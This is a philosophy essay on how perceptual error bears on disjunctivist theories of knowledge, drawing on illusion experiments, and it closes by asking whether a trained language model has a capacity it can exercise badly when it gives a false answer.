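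An asymmetry can arise even when nobody's judgement is impaired. Suppose a woman goes deaf overnight and wakes in a silent house. Her mind is clear, but she cannot yet tell that she is deaf. The morning before, she could tell that she was not deaf because she could hear the kitchen clock ticking. A sceptic will answer that the two mornings sounded different to her, whereas the scarves look the same. To reject premise 2 in the shopper's case, we have to find something the shopper has to go on at the window but lacks under the lamps, as the woman had the ticking.

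### Rödl on the grounds of belief

Sebastian Rödl, a German philosopher, thinks the shopper does have something more at the window. In a passage from *Self-Consciousness* (2007) that McDowell quotes, he says the sceptic assumes that a person would believe the same thing on the same grounds whether or not her senses fooled her. If the shopper had the same grounds in both places, they could not establish that the scarf is green. But at the window her ground is that she sees the scarf to be green. She cannot have this ground under the lamps, because nobody can see a blue scarf to be green. So her ground at the window rules out her being under the lamps looking at a blue scarf.

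Rödl expects the objection that she can never know whether she has this ground, since she would also think she had it under the lamps. He answers that this repeats the original mistake. When something fools her, she doesn't know it, but it doesn't follow that she also fails to know her situation when nothing fools her. If she knows that the scarf is green because she sees that it is, then she also knows that she sees it. She can therefore tell her situation apart from any in which she would be wrong about the scarf, because in those she would not see that it is green.

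Rödl claims that the shopper's grounds differ between the two places and that at the window she knows which grounds she has. Langsam (2021), in *McDowell's infallibilism and the nature of knowledge*, discusses an argument that threatens the first claim. He adapts it from Michael Huemer, who defends the view that appearances justify beliefs. McDowell accepts that it appears to the shopper in both places that the scarf is green. Her experience also has the property that the fact is making itself manifest to her, but only at the window. But if the shared appearance is what leads her to believe that the scarf is green, that appearance seems to be her ground both times.

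Langsam accepts that both experiences produce the belief because of the appearance they share, and that both beliefs can be rational. But he denies that this appearance is what makes one of them knowledge. Knowledge requires what he calls, after McDowell, "cognitive purchase" on the fact, which only the experience at the window provides. Similarly, two tenants might believe that the rent is going up, one because of a letter from the landlord and the other because of a convincing forgery. Both read the same words, but only the first learned of the increase from the landlord. Rödl's first claim can still hold in this form if "ground" means what entitles the shopper to her belief, not merely what prompted it.

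### What reflection can miss

A sceptic could give up premise 2 as a claim about people in general and keep it for experiences. According to Longworth, she would then also need the premise that reflection can detect every essential feature of an experience. He uses "reflection" to mean considering one's experience from the inside, without looking for further evidence about the world.

Suppose someone hallucinates a green scarf and cannot tell by reflection that she isn't seeing one. According to the added premise, her hallucination has no essential feature that seeing a green scarf lacks, because she would be able to detect such a feature. The hallucination does not guarantee that there is a green scarf, so the sceptic concludes that seeing one doesn't either.

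The same reasoning clearly fails for coins, since a genuine coin comes from the mint even if a good counterfeit looks just like it. The added premise implies that experiences differ from coins because nothing essential to an experience is hidden from the person who has it.

Even with this premise, the last step needs a further assumption. McDowell and Rödl can say that the presence of the green scarf is an essential feature of seeing it, and that someone who sees it can detect this feature by reflection, so seeing has no hidden features. The scarf's absence from the hallucination is a problem for them only if it counts as an essential feature of the hallucination, which the person should be able to detect. The sceptic therefore has to claim that people can detect whatever their experiences lack as well as whatever they contain. This is much less plausible, since a host can recognise every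 guest in the room without noticing that someone she invited is missing.

Longworth thinks that without an argument for the added premise, we can leave open that seeing guarantees truths about the world and hallucinating does not. Reflection then has limits that no amount of care or practice can remove. He doubts that fallibility is what makes people reluctant to accept such limits, and suspects that they are attached to the idea that we are infallible about something. If so, an argument that began with our mistakes about scarves depends on our being unable to make certain kinds of mistakes about our own minds.

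### One capacity for seeing and for knowing that one sees

McDowell thinks that the capacity to know colours by sight is also the capacity to know, when one does, that sight is how one knows them. He calls it "a single capacity, self-consciously possessed and exercised". He does not claim that we are infallible about any of this. If someone asks the shopper at the window how she knows the scarf's colour, she can answer "I can see it", and she finds this out by looking at the scarf. The sceptic imagines that she must also examine her looking to check that it went well. If that check needed a separate inner capacity, she might have nothing to go on except how things seemed to her, but McDowell denies that she has to make it.

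In *Disjunctivism, Skepticism, and the First Person*, Haddock finds the same idea in McDowell's early work on how we know other people's feelings. McDowell argued that someone can see a man expressing his pain, and that she can know that this is what she sees through the same fallible capacity by which she knows that he is in pain. He was replying to the view, held by many philosophers, that we first observe what the man says and does, described without mentioning his feelings, and then infer that he is in pain.

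The capacity can fail in both roles. Under the lamps, the shopper is wrong about the scarf's colour and wrong to think she can see it. McDowell answers the argument from fallibility the same way in both cases. Her failure under the lamps does not prevent her from knowing the colour at the window, or from knowing that she sees it. The customer who distrusts her eyes about the green tie does not yet know its colour, so she is not an exception to McDowell's claim, which is about people who do.

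A natural objection is that McDowell has assumed what was in doubt. The sceptic asked how the shopper could know that she sees the scarf's colour. McDowell answered that if she knows the colour by sight, she also knows that she sees it, but the sceptic doubts that she knows the colour at all. She could reason the same way under the lamps, just as confidently, and it would not help her. Langsam reports a similar objection from Crispin Wright, that disjunctivism gives us no way to answer ordinary scepticism about perception.

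Whether this matters depends on what McDowell is trying to do. The argument from indiscriminable error was supposed to show that if we are fallible, we never know anything by perception. McDowell can block it by describing a coherent way in which fallible people could know things and know that they know them, without proving that anyone is in this position. Wright is right that McDowell has not shown the shopper's doubters that she knows anything, but they will need a different argument for their doubt.

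Haddock thinks that even the limited reply fails if we understand self-knowledge as knowledge of a further truth. The shopper's statement "I see that the scarf is green" can be false, so making it does not show that it is true. She could add "I know that I see it", but that and any further statement of the same kind can be false too. Starting with something that cannot be false, as Descartes wanted to, doesn't help either. When the shopper says "I think that the scarf is green", what she says is bound to be true. But whatever follows from a thought that cannot be false cannot be false either, so it does not follow that the scarf is green, because it might have been blue.

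Haddock's solution is that "I see that the scarf is green" expresses the same thought as "the scarf is green", but in a way that reveals it to be true. He relies on Elizabeth Anscombe's argument that "I" does not refer to anyone. She thought that to explain how a word refers to something, we have to convey how its users think of that thing. The rule that "I" refers to whoever says it does not convey how any speaker thinks of herself. If "I" does not refer, "I see" adds no claim about a person that we would have to verify separately.

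This is hard to believe, because the scarf would have been green even if it had stayed in a drawer where nobody saw it. Haddock could answer that this describes the shopper's words from outside, whereas he is talking about what she expresses in using them. But the shopper herself can think that the scarf was green before she saw it, and this thought makes no sense if seeing that it is green adds nothing to its being green. McDowell's claim that there is one capacity does not obviously require there to be only one thought. A chess player can see in a single look both that her queen is in danger and which piece threatens it.

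### The distinguishability problem

Duncan Pritchard defends epistemological disjunctivism, a view inspired by McDowell. He holds that in the best cases, the shopper's reason for believing that the scarf is green is that she sees that it is, and that she can know by reflection alone that she has this reason. This leads to what he calls the distinguishability problem. If the shopper knows by reflection that she sees that the scarf is green, she can work out that she does not merely seem to see it, because nobody can do both. So it seems she can distinguish seeing from merely seeming to see. But almost everyone, including Pritchard, thinks that we cannot distinguish some illusions and hallucinations from seeing.

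In *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, Dennis (2014) argues that this is also a problem for McDowell. McDowell grants the sceptic that genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable, but argues that perceptual warrant can still be conclusive. According to Dennis, these positions are inconsistent, so McDowell must either deny that the experiences are indistinguishable or give up conclusive warrant.

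McDowell could choose the first option without giving up much. He has granted that some defective exercises are indistinguishable from sound ones at the time, which concerns what the shopper can tell under the lamps. Rödl says outright that she can tell the difference when she is at the window. On this reading, the experiences are indistinguishable in only one direction, and the inconsistency disappears. Dennis thinks the response available in McDowell's work relies on a mistaken conception of fallibility.

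A reply of this kind also has to explain why a capacity that lets the shopper know at the window that she sees the scarf's colour gives her no hint under the lamps that she doesn't. Langsam complains that McDowell never explains why appearances don't equip us to trust only the true ones. But McDowell's claim that a single capacity gives her knowledge both of the colour and of her seeing it suggests an explanation, since whatever spoils one kind of knowledge will then tend to spoil the other. If she knew that she was seeing the colour through a second capacity, we might expect that capacity to keep working under the lamps, so that she could tell something was wrong. McDowell's claim therefore does more than offer an escape from the sceptic, though this doesn't show that it is true.

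Pritchard's own solution is to distinguish two kinds of support for a belief. A visitor to a zoo may be unable to tell by looking whether an animal is a zebra or a mule painted to look like one. She still has good reason to think it isn't a painted mule, because she knows how zoos work and how pointless such a trick would be. Her evidence favours "zebra" even though her eyesight cannot discriminate between the two. In the same way, the shopper might know that she does not merely seem to see a green scarf, although she cannot discriminate between seeing one and merely seeming to see one.

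The visitor's reasons, however, come from ordinary experience of the world. The shopper has similar reasons, since she knows that shops seldom tint their lamps and that healthy people seldom hallucinate. But she did not learn these things by reflection alone, and Pritchard says that she can know by reflection alone that she sees. He would need some other kind of reason to think that she sees, and it isn't clear what that could be.

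Someone who does not insist on reflection can use such background knowledge freely. Leite argues that Austin shows, at least in outline, how an ordinary person can be right to say that she knows she isn't dreaming because her experience is nothing like a dream. This answer relies on what people have found out about dreams, and it is a sensible one to give someone who wonders whether she is dreaming. But the shopper could not use the corresponding answer about lighting to tell which lights she was under, because she knows that shops seldom tint their lights even when she is under tinted ones. That knowledge makes her belief reasonable in both places, so it cannot be what makes her warrant conclusive in one.

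McDowell admits, in a passage quoted in Graham and Pedersen's *Dretske & McDowell on perceptual knowledge, conclusive reasons, and epistemological disjunctivism*, that there is "an irreducible element" of "kindness from the world" in whether someone is in a position like seeing that things are so. The shopper at the window may therefore be lucky, but luck in getting into a position to know something need not spoil the knowledge. A man who happens to walk past an open door and hears his neighbours announce their engagement is lucky to find out, but once he has heard them it is no accident that his belief is true.

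### Which accounts of error need the self-knowledge claim

The defective-exercise account can explain error without the self-knowledge claim. One can hold that the shopper exercised her capacity badly under the lamps and well at the window without saying whether she knew at the window that she had exercised it well. McDowell needs the claim because he also wants her seeing to be a reason she can give for her belief. Kern needs something similar because she thinks that exercising a capacity for knowledge includes representing the exercise as agreeing with the capacity.

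In the version of the sceptic's argument that applies to Millar, a shopper who recognises that the scarf is green is, for all she knows, not exercising her ability to recognise green things at all. Millar can reject premise 2, as McDowell does. He can also reject premise 4, since he thinks that a cook can recognise a lemon without first knowing that there is no lemon-shaped soap nearby. If he wants the shopper to know that she sees the colour, he can say that she has a second ability, to recognise when she is seeing something, which she exercises only when she succeeds. But her knowledge of the colour does not depend on this second ability. Haddock complains that disjunctivists like Millar have changed the subject and left the sceptic unanswered by giving up the connection between knowledge and self-knowledge. That would be fair if the sceptic had asked whether the shopper could vindicate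 her belief from her own point of view, but it is less fair if the question was whether she knows the scarf's colour.

How well the misleading-appearance account fares depends on what its defenders think an experience is. The wine drinker's mistake doesn't help the sceptic, because she could have avoided it by paying attention. For Brewer, the shopper's experiences of a blue scarf and a green one differ because their objects do, even if both scarves look green to her. He can therefore deny, without relying on the self-knowledge claim, that reflection reveals everything essential to an experience. The argument is most threatening to someone who thinks, like the Epicureans or the sense-datum theorists, that sight gives the shopper the same thing in both places. On that view, the sceptic can show without premise 2 that the shopper's experience doesn't settle the scarf's colour. The shopper can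 know how the scarf looks, but to infer its colour she has to rely on what she knows about shops and lamps, and she knew all of that when she got the colour wrong.

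## What evidence would favour one account over another

If all we know is that a shopper mistook a blue scarf for a green one under tinted lamps, any of the three accounts of her error could be right. To choose between them, we need to know more about how she went wrong. None of the philosophers discussed so far lists the facts that would matter, but their accounts suggest different answers to four questions. Psychologists' experiments on visual illusions bear on these questions.

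### Four tests

The test of a person's grounds is whether she had everything she needed at the time to get the right answer. Longworth's wine drinker had what she needed if she can later name the wine just by remembering how it tasted. The shopper lacked it, because a blue scarf under those lamps reflects much the same light to her eyes as a green one by the window.

A false appearance persists if it remains after the person has corrected her judgement. Suppose a shopper judges that a scarf is green, then reads "blue" on the label and corrects herself. If the scarf still looks green to her, the false appearance has persisted.

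The test of recovery is whether a person gets the right answer once the interference stops, without any new training. A shopper who mistook a blue scarf for a green one can carry it to the window and see that it is blue. Someone who had never learnt to tell blue from green would still get it wrong at the window.

If circumstances explain a mistake, people should make it only in abnormal conditions. Misjudging a colour under a shop's tinted lamps fits this explanation, because few shops have such lamps. But a straight stick looks bent in any pond, so the mistake of thinking it is bent is harder to explain this way.

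The table shows what to expect on each account. The misleading-appearance account has two columns, one for Brewer's version and one for mistakes like the wine drinker's.

| Test | Defective exercise | No exercise | Misleading look | Misjudged experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds: did she have all she needed? | Yes or no | Usually no | No | Yes |
| Persistence: does the false appearance outlast the false judgement? | Only while something interferes | Yes or no | Yes | No |
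| Recovery: does she get it right once nothing interferes? | Yes, unless she had more to learn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circumstances: does the mistake need abnormal conditions? | Yes, unless she had more to learn | Usually yes | No | No |

Recovery is mainly evidence about whether the person had the capacity in the first place. All sides need to know that before they can argue about what happened to the capacity, so recovery does little to favour one account over another.

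The defective-exercise and no-exercise accounts are also hard to tell apart. McDowell and Millar would both expect a trained person to do well in ordinary conditions and to recover when conditions improve. They come closest to disagreeing about errors made by people who have adequate grounds. When a bookkeeper who can add forgets to carry a 1, she has both numbers in front of her, so Millar has to explain why she did not exercise her ability. He can say that her attention lapsed, but McDowell would give the same explanation for why she exercised it badly. It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between the two accounts.

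The tests are more useful for separating both of these accounts from the misleading-look account. The "circumstances" entry for defective exercise reflects Kern's view rather than McDowell's, since McDowell does not need a guarantee of success in favourable conditions. If people with good eyesight regularly go wrong in good conditions, that counts against Kern and in favour of Brewer.

### The Müller-Lyer lines after measurement

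The Müller-Lyer illusion passes the test of persistence, because the lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. It also passes the test of recovery, since the lines look equal when she covers the hashes at the ends with strips of paper, without her having to learn anything. The illusion occurs in normal conditions, on an ordinary page in good light.

On the table, these results favour a misleading look. They count clearly against the view that she merely misjudged a sound experience.

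Persistent illusions are less decisive against the view that error is a defective exercise of a capacity. A man with a cracked lens in his glasses still sees a line across everything after he finds the crack, and nobody would say that his glasses are working properly. So persistence shows that the false appearance does not depend on the false judgement, but it does not show that sight produces the appearance when working as it should. We would also need to know that nothing is interfering, and Kern would count the hashes as interference.

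The test of grounds is harder to apply. When someone looks at the diagram straight on, the two lines cast images of equal length on her retina, so in a sense her eyes receive the correct information. She cannot use it by looking, or she would see that the lines are equal. It may be lost at an early stage of vision, or some other part of her visual system may still have it. Experiments on a different illusion were supposed to show that the correct information survives.

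### Reaching for the Ebbinghaus discs

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc with small circles around it looks larger than an equal disc with large circles around it. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, used thin discs that people could pick up. When we reach for an object, we open our finger and thumb wider for a larger one before we touch it, so the opening gives a measure of size that doesn't depend on what anyone says. In some trials the discs were equal but looked different, and in others they differed but looked equal. The illusion strongly affected the judgements of the 14 participants, but the true size of a disc largely determined how wide they opened their hands.

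This result became important evidence for David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's two-visual-systems hypothesis, that one pathway in the brain serves conscious perception and another guides action. If they are right, a person who wrongly believes that one disc is larger also has accurate information about its size, which she uses to reach for it.

The word "largely" matters, because the illusion had some effect on the hand even in the original experiment. Participants opened their hands 1.6 mm wider when small circles surrounded the disc, according to figures collected by Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016) in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*. Effects in the six studies they list range from 0.95 mm to that 1.6 mm. Smeets and Brenner (2006), in *10 Years of Illusions*, complained that people had simplified the original finding into the claim that action is immune to illusions. They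 identified four steps in this simplification and argued that later research had made three of them doubtful.

One reason the hand seemed to resist the illusion is that the two tasks were not comparable. Participants judged the discs by comparing them with each other, but they picked up only one at a time. Comparing two discs directly produces an illusion about 50% larger than the sum of the effects found by comparing each disc separately with a neutral one.

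Goodale's group suggested that the effect on the hand might come from avoiding obstacles, rather than from the disc looking larger. In the usual display, the large circles leave room for a finger next to the disc, but the small circles are too close, so people might open their hands wider to reach around them. If so, how wide they open their hands should depend on the gap between the disc and the circles, not on the size of the circles.

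Kopiske and colleagues tested this with 144 people, 36 in each of four laboratories, and registered their methods in advance. They used discs 28, 30 and 32 mm across, and combined large and small circles with large and small gaps. Shutter glasses closed once a participant's hand had moved 20 mm, so nobody could correct a reach by watching it. In the traditional displays, people opened their hands 1.15 mm wider for a disc among small circles than among large ones. In the crucial comparison, they opened their hands half a millimetre wider for small circles with a wide gap than for large circles with a narrow one. This is the difference expected from the illusion. If the circles acted as obstacles, people should have opened their hands wider for the large circles.

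For each participant, the experimenters also found pairs of discs that looked equal but differed in size. On average, a disc of 30.63 mm among large circles matched one of 29.48 mm among small circles. If people reach according to true size, they should have opened their hands wider for the larger disc. The difference in hand opening was about 1% of the disc's size, which was not reliably different from zero. It was also almost the same as a slight difference in size that people still saw between the discs.

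The evidence from differences between individuals is weaker. If one estimate of size guides both judging and reaching, people who show a strong illusion in one task should tend to show a strong illusion in the other. Five of the nine correlations between reaching and judging were reliably above zero, but they were small. The team's preregistered analysis gave a mixed result, and an analysis they chose later, because they thought it more appropriate, gave a clearer one.

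Whitwell and Goodale criticised the replication, and Kopiske and colleagues published a reply. Whitwell, Garach and colleagues later returned to the 1995 task, tracking eye movements, and again concluded that perceiving an object and reaching for it rely on different representations. Where people looked did not explain the difference. Kopiske and colleagues also mention a 2008 experiment with another illusion, the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one object look larger than another. People opened their hands wider for the object that was really larger, even though it looked smaller. The 2016 study is much larger than any of the six earlier ones it lists and deals with their main weaknesses, so it is best to assume that the Ebbinghaus illusion does affect reaching, though it would be rash to extend this to every illusion.

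If one mistaken estimate of size guides both judging and reaching, the mistake arises before judgement. This is further evidence that people are not just misjudging an accurate experience of the discs. It is compatible both with the view that the discs' appearance is misleading and with the view that the person badly exercised her capacity to see sizes.

Even if Goodale is right and the hand receives the true size, this would not show that the person had grounds for the right answer. McDowell thinks a ground must be something she can give as her reason, and she cannot give a reason that only her grip reveals. She could acquire one by reaching for the disc and noticing how far apart her fingers were, but she would then be learning the size in a new way. To test whether she had grounds, we therefore have to ask whether she could use the correct information in making her judgement, not just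 whether it was somewhere in her brain.

### Motion illusions as best estimates

A thin rhombus moving horizontally across a screen appears to move horizontally if it stands out clearly from the background, but diagonally if it is faint. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally in either case. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) argue that these errors are what we should expect from a good estimate, rather than a sign that the visual system handles faint shapes carelessly.

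The difficulty is that a small part of a moving edge shows only how fast the edge is moving at right angles to itself. Any movement along its own length is invisible. Each edge of the rhombus therefore fits a whole range of velocities, and the slowest of these is at right angles to the edge. Weiss and colleagues add two assumptions, that visual measurements contain random error and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. They then combine these by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

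P(velocity | image) ∝ P(velocity) × P(image | velocity)

The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so a slow diagonal movement fits the measurements almost as well as the true horizontal one. Measurements of a clear rhombus are precise enough to rule out the diagonal, but those of a faint one are not, so the assumption about slow movement tips the estimate towards the diagonal. The edges of a fat rhombus point in more varied directions, so no slow diagonal movement fits them all.

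The model also explains why faint patterns seem to move more slowly than clear ones, which may be one reason why drivers speed up in fog. For a pattern that can move only along one line, and measurements that happen to contain no error, their formula reduces to

estimated speed = true speed × C / (C + r)

where C increases with the square of the contrast, and r is the variance of the measurement error divided by the variance of the speeds that the model treats as likely. Suppose C is nine times r. The estimate is then 90% of the true speed. If the contrast falls to a third, C falls to a ninth and becomes equal to r, so the estimate is only half the true speed. It is too low even though the measurements were exact, because the model has to allow for the possibility that they were not.

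Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses that varied from thin to fat, 100 times each, and asked them to indicate the direction of movement with a computer mouse. The model fitted their answers closely. It has one adjustable number, the ratio of the two variances, and making the square root of that ratio ten times larger or smaller did not change the general pattern. The model also reproduced many published results on other moving patterns, but the researchers set the number by hand for each experiment, and the model fitted the details of data on perceived speed poorly. *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2005) later refined the model to account for variation between trials as well.

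This result is awkward for anyone who thinks that illusions are defective exercises of sight. Geisler, in a commentary published with the paper, notes that such illusions may be just what a rational system would produce, though people usually blame them on an imprecise mechanism. If slow movements are more common, a visual system without the bias would make larger errors on average. It seems perverse to say that a person's sight worked badly when it gave her the best possible estimate. Brewer and others who think that sight can work well and still mislead can explain this result much more easily.

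How awkward it is depends on whether the estimate is the best one. Weiss and colleagues admit that they had no direct evidence for either assumption, and conclude only that many motion illusions come from a strategy that is "optimal under reasonable assumptions". If slow movements are no more common than fast ones, the bias would be a fault. They suggest measuring how often things move at different speeds, which would help to settle this.

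Even if the estimate is the best possible, someone who thinks error is a defective exercise of a capacity for knowledge can blame the circumstances. McDowell and Kern define sight as a capacity for knowledge, and a best estimate is often not knowledge. A doctor with a smudged X-ray may reason perfectly and reach the most probable diagnosis, but if it is wrong, she does not know what is the matter with the patient. We can blame the smudge without criticising the doctor. Similarly, when a driver in fog underestimates the speed of the car ahead, sight has failed to give the driver knowledge, and the fog explains why.

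Kern can use the model to say which circumstances are good, because we can measure contrast without checking whether people get the answer right. The higher the contrast, the closer the estimate comes to the true speed. But C / (C + r) never reaches 1, so on this model there is always some error, however good the conditions. Kern could answer that people know by sight that a car is moving at roughly walking pace, not that it is moving at exactly 5 km an hour. Sight could then guarantee knowledge of the approximate speed when the contrast is high enough.

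It is harder to blame the circumstances for the Ebbinghaus illusion. The participants looked almost straight down at white discs with black outlines from about 50 cm away, and nearly any description of good conditions for seeing sizes would include that. That leaves only the surrounding circles to blame, but most things we see have other things around them. Blaming the circumstances also does not favour defective exercise over Millar's account, because he can say that nobody can exercise an ability to see speeds in thick fog.

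### Whether perceptual psychology refutes disjunctivism

Burge thinks that psychology has already decided one of these disputes, because disjunctivism conflicts with the science of perception. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, presents Burge's argument as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The same stimulation of the senses can lead to accurate perception in one setting and misperception in another.
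2. The same stimulation always produces the same kind of perceptual state.
3. Accurate perceptions and misperceptions never share a kind of perceptual state.

Suppose a traveller sees an oasis, and on another day sees a mirage that sends exactly the same light to her eyes. Claim 2 implies that she is in the same kind of state both times, which contradicts claim 3.

There is good evidence for claim 1. For instance, if there are no landmarks, someone standing still cannot tell a chair 15 metres away from a larger one at 20 metres, because the difference between the images in her two eyes is too small at that distance. Burge calls claim 2 the proximality principle and considers it basic to the science. He restricts it to cases in which the perceiver's psychology is the same and nothing malfunctions or interferes. Light reaching the eye is compatible with many different scenes, and psychologists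 try to find the regular principles by which the visual system arrives at one of them. The bias towards slow speeds would be one such principle. If such principles take the visual system from stimulation to perception, the same stimulation should produce the same perception, so Burge rejects claim 3.

Goldhaber agrees with McDowell that disjunctivism about warrant does not need claim 3, and supports this by pointing out that psychologists classify perceptual states mainly by what people report and what they can tell apart, not by warrant. Similarly, a botanist who puts a poppy in a wheat field and a poppy in a flower bed in the same species does not contradict a farmer who calls only the one in the wheat field a weed. Goldhaber adds that disjunctivists have a reason to accept a shared kind of state in which it appears to the traveller that there is an oasis, because it would explain why she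 cannot tell that she is looking at a mirage.

Burge's considered definition of disjunctivism is more careful than claim 3. He defines it as the view that the two states share no kind that is specific to them, fundamental and relevant to explanation. Burge complains that McDowell overlooked parts of this definition when McDowell denied that it applied to him. Goldhaber answers that what counts as fundamental depends on what we are trying to explain. We can treat the shared state as fundamental when explaining how people see depth, and the difference in warrant as fundamental when explaining how they know there is an oasis. This seems right, and Burge himself writes, in a passage Goldhaber quotes, that "notions of warrant do not appear in psychology".

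Goldhaber suspects that Burge's real objection comes from the theory of knowledge. Burge thinks that if seeing gave us conclusive warrant, evidence against what we see would have no rational force, and that people do not reason this way. Goldhaber grants that a false belief, like the tie customer's belief about the shop's lighting, can make it irrational for someone to trust her eyes. But he says that her warrant remains and that she can rely on it again once she gives up the false belief. Experiments on vision cannot settle this disagreement.

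This defence works for disjunctivism about warrant, but it does not automatically extend to views about the nature of experience. Subotić (2023), in *Misfiring*, turns to the part of Burge's attack that Goldhaber leaves aside. Brewer looks more vulnerable here than McDowell, since on Brewer's view the experiences of a green scarf and a blue one could differ in their basic character even if the scarves sent the same light to the eye. He would have to say that this difference does not matter for psychologists' explanations, and it is less obvious that he can, since psychologists also try to explain how things look.

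Brewer and McDowell could agree about every measurement of what someone saw and still disagree about whether her sight did what it is for. For example, an Ames room is a distorted room that looks rectangular through a peephole, so that a person in one corner looks like a giant. Goldhaber reports that researchers often describe the visual system as functioning correctly when someone looks into such a room. They mean that the system followed its usual principles, which does not commit them to Brewer's view that sight can work properly and mislead. McDowell can agree with them and still hold that the viewer exercised her capacity to know the shapes of rooms defectively, because she did not come to know the shape of this one.

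## Whether a learned system has a capacity that it could exercise badly

When someone looks into an Ames room, nobody doubts that she has a capacity to see shapes. With a learned system, a machine whose behaviour comes from training on data, we can't take the capacity for granted. Suppose a language model outputs the claim that the delegates signed the American Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. Congress adopted the text that day, but most of the delegates signed it on 2 August. The answer is false, but it is a defective exercise of a capacity only if the model has a capacity with a standard that the answer fails to meet. The user's wish for the right date isn't enough to create such a standard, just as wanting a coin to land tails doesn't mean the coin has done something badly when it lands heads.

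### Organisms and self-conscious knowers

Fix would deny that the model has any capacity, since he thinks only organisms have capacities and everything else has only what he calls vulnerabilities. A person can walk well or badly, but a person blown up by a bomb cannot explode well or badly, because there is no standard for how exploding should go. On this view, the false date is just an event in a machine, not a capacity exercised badly.

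Fix tests whether an organism's potentiality is a capacity by asking whether the organism can develop or exercise it well or badly. A language model seems to pass the same test, because its answers to sums improve during training and some of them are still wrong. Fix could reply that the answers are better or worse only for us, just as a calculator's wrong total matters only to the shopkeeper using it. But he would need to explain why only an organism can have a standard of its own. His contrast between organisms and rocks doesn't settle this, because rocks, unlike language models, aren't trained.

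Austin and colleagues explain the mistakes of organisms in terms of causal feedback and flourishing, which suggests one way to explain a model's mistakes. A model receives feedback during training, but it is hard to say what flourishing would be for a model.

McDowell and Kern set a different condition, since both think that people exercise their capacity for knowledge self-consciously. If language models are not self-conscious, they do not have this capacity. A model can print "I know this because I checked the records", but the text it learnt from is full of such explanations, so the sentence is poor evidence of self-knowledge. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar argument about consciousness plausible. On this argument, training on people's reports of their experiences could fully explain why a model produces such reports.

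This excludes models from the kind of knowledge McDowell and Kern describe, but a simpler capacity might still have a standard, as a dog's capacity to follow a scent seems to.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that language models produce bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech made without concern for whether it is true. A student who hasn't done the reading and speaks in class just to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting, even if what they say happens to be right.

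They argue that a chatbot is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text like a person's. They also reject the common term "hallucination" for its false statements, because hallucinating is unusual for a person, while a model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. If this is right, the false date is not a failed attempt to know anything.

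*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website, replies that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit does not apply to something that isn't an agent. It recommends studying the structure of language models instead, and says the danger lies in programs that simulate expertise without logical grounding. The reply has some force, because Hicks, Humphries and Slater admit that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, even though a rock cannot care about truth either. They answer that a chatbot, unlike a rock, produces what look like statements.

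That may be reason enough to call the output bullshit, but it doesn't show that the model has no standard to meet. A thermometer has no intentions and doesn't care about the temperature, yet it can be faulty. So a model's lack of intentions shows at most that it is not a sincere speaker. The post doesn't show that a model has a capacity either, since things that aren't agents might not have capacities.

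The argument from design is harder to answer. In a more general version that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss, training a model to predict text already explains what it does, so we need not credit it with reasoning. They reply that "predicting the next piece of text" describes many different tasks. To continue "2 + 2 =" correctly, a model has to produce a sum, and to continue an argument about Socrates, it has to produce the conclusion. A model could therefore learn to add as part of learning to predict text.

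They also point out that we can explain a person's actions by her neurons without denying that she has beliefs. And we can't work out which questions a model will get right just from knowing that it predicts text, whereas if we credit it with a capacity to add, we can infer that it will get other sums right too. These replies allow that a model could have capacities besides prediction, but they don't establish that any particular model does.

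Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that a process much like artificial selection gave chatbots the function of imitating human speech. If training can give chatbots that function, it might also give them the function of answering correctly.

### Functions from selection and training

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain how something can have a function that nobody intended. A heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, which is why we can say that it malfunctions.

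Some failures are not malfunctions. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are usually insects. A healthy frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. The frog is working normally, but the conditions differ from those in which snapping fed its ancestors. Even in normal conditions, a healthy part may fail to perform its function. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs, although very few do.

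Training can give a language model functions in a similar way. After each batch of examples, the training program slightly changes the model's many adjustable numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have reduced the error. The mechanisms in the finished model are therefore there because of what they did during training. Millikan applies her account to learning as well as to evolution, so the model's lack of ancestors does not rule this out.

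These functions can differ from what the designers wanted. If the people rating a model's answers prefer confident-sounding ones, training will strengthen whatever makes answers sound confident, even if the designers hoped for accuracy. This partly answers the objection that a machine's standards are only those of its users.

A model can go wrong in several ways. If a faulty memory chip corrupts its parameters and it prints nonsense, it malfunctions. If someone asks it a question in a cipher that hardly occurs in its training text, it may answer wrongly even though it is working normally, because the conditions are abnormal. But an intact model gave the false date in reply to an ordinary question. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which function we judge it by.

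In the first stage of training, the program penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose that 70% of the passages that answer the question about the Declaration give 4 July and 30% give 2 August. If the model gives the two dates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its average penalty is

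−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

If the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the true date and 0.01 to the false one, the average penalty would be about 3.23. Training therefore pushes the model towards the popular mistake, because "4 July" is the best prediction of how such a passage will continue.

Developers then train the model further to give correct and helpful answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe how developers train reasoning models using selected examples of step-by-step reasoning and rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. If the rewards depend on correctness, answering correctly becomes part of what the model's mechanisms are for. By this standard "4 July" is a failure, though it was a success by the standard of prediction.

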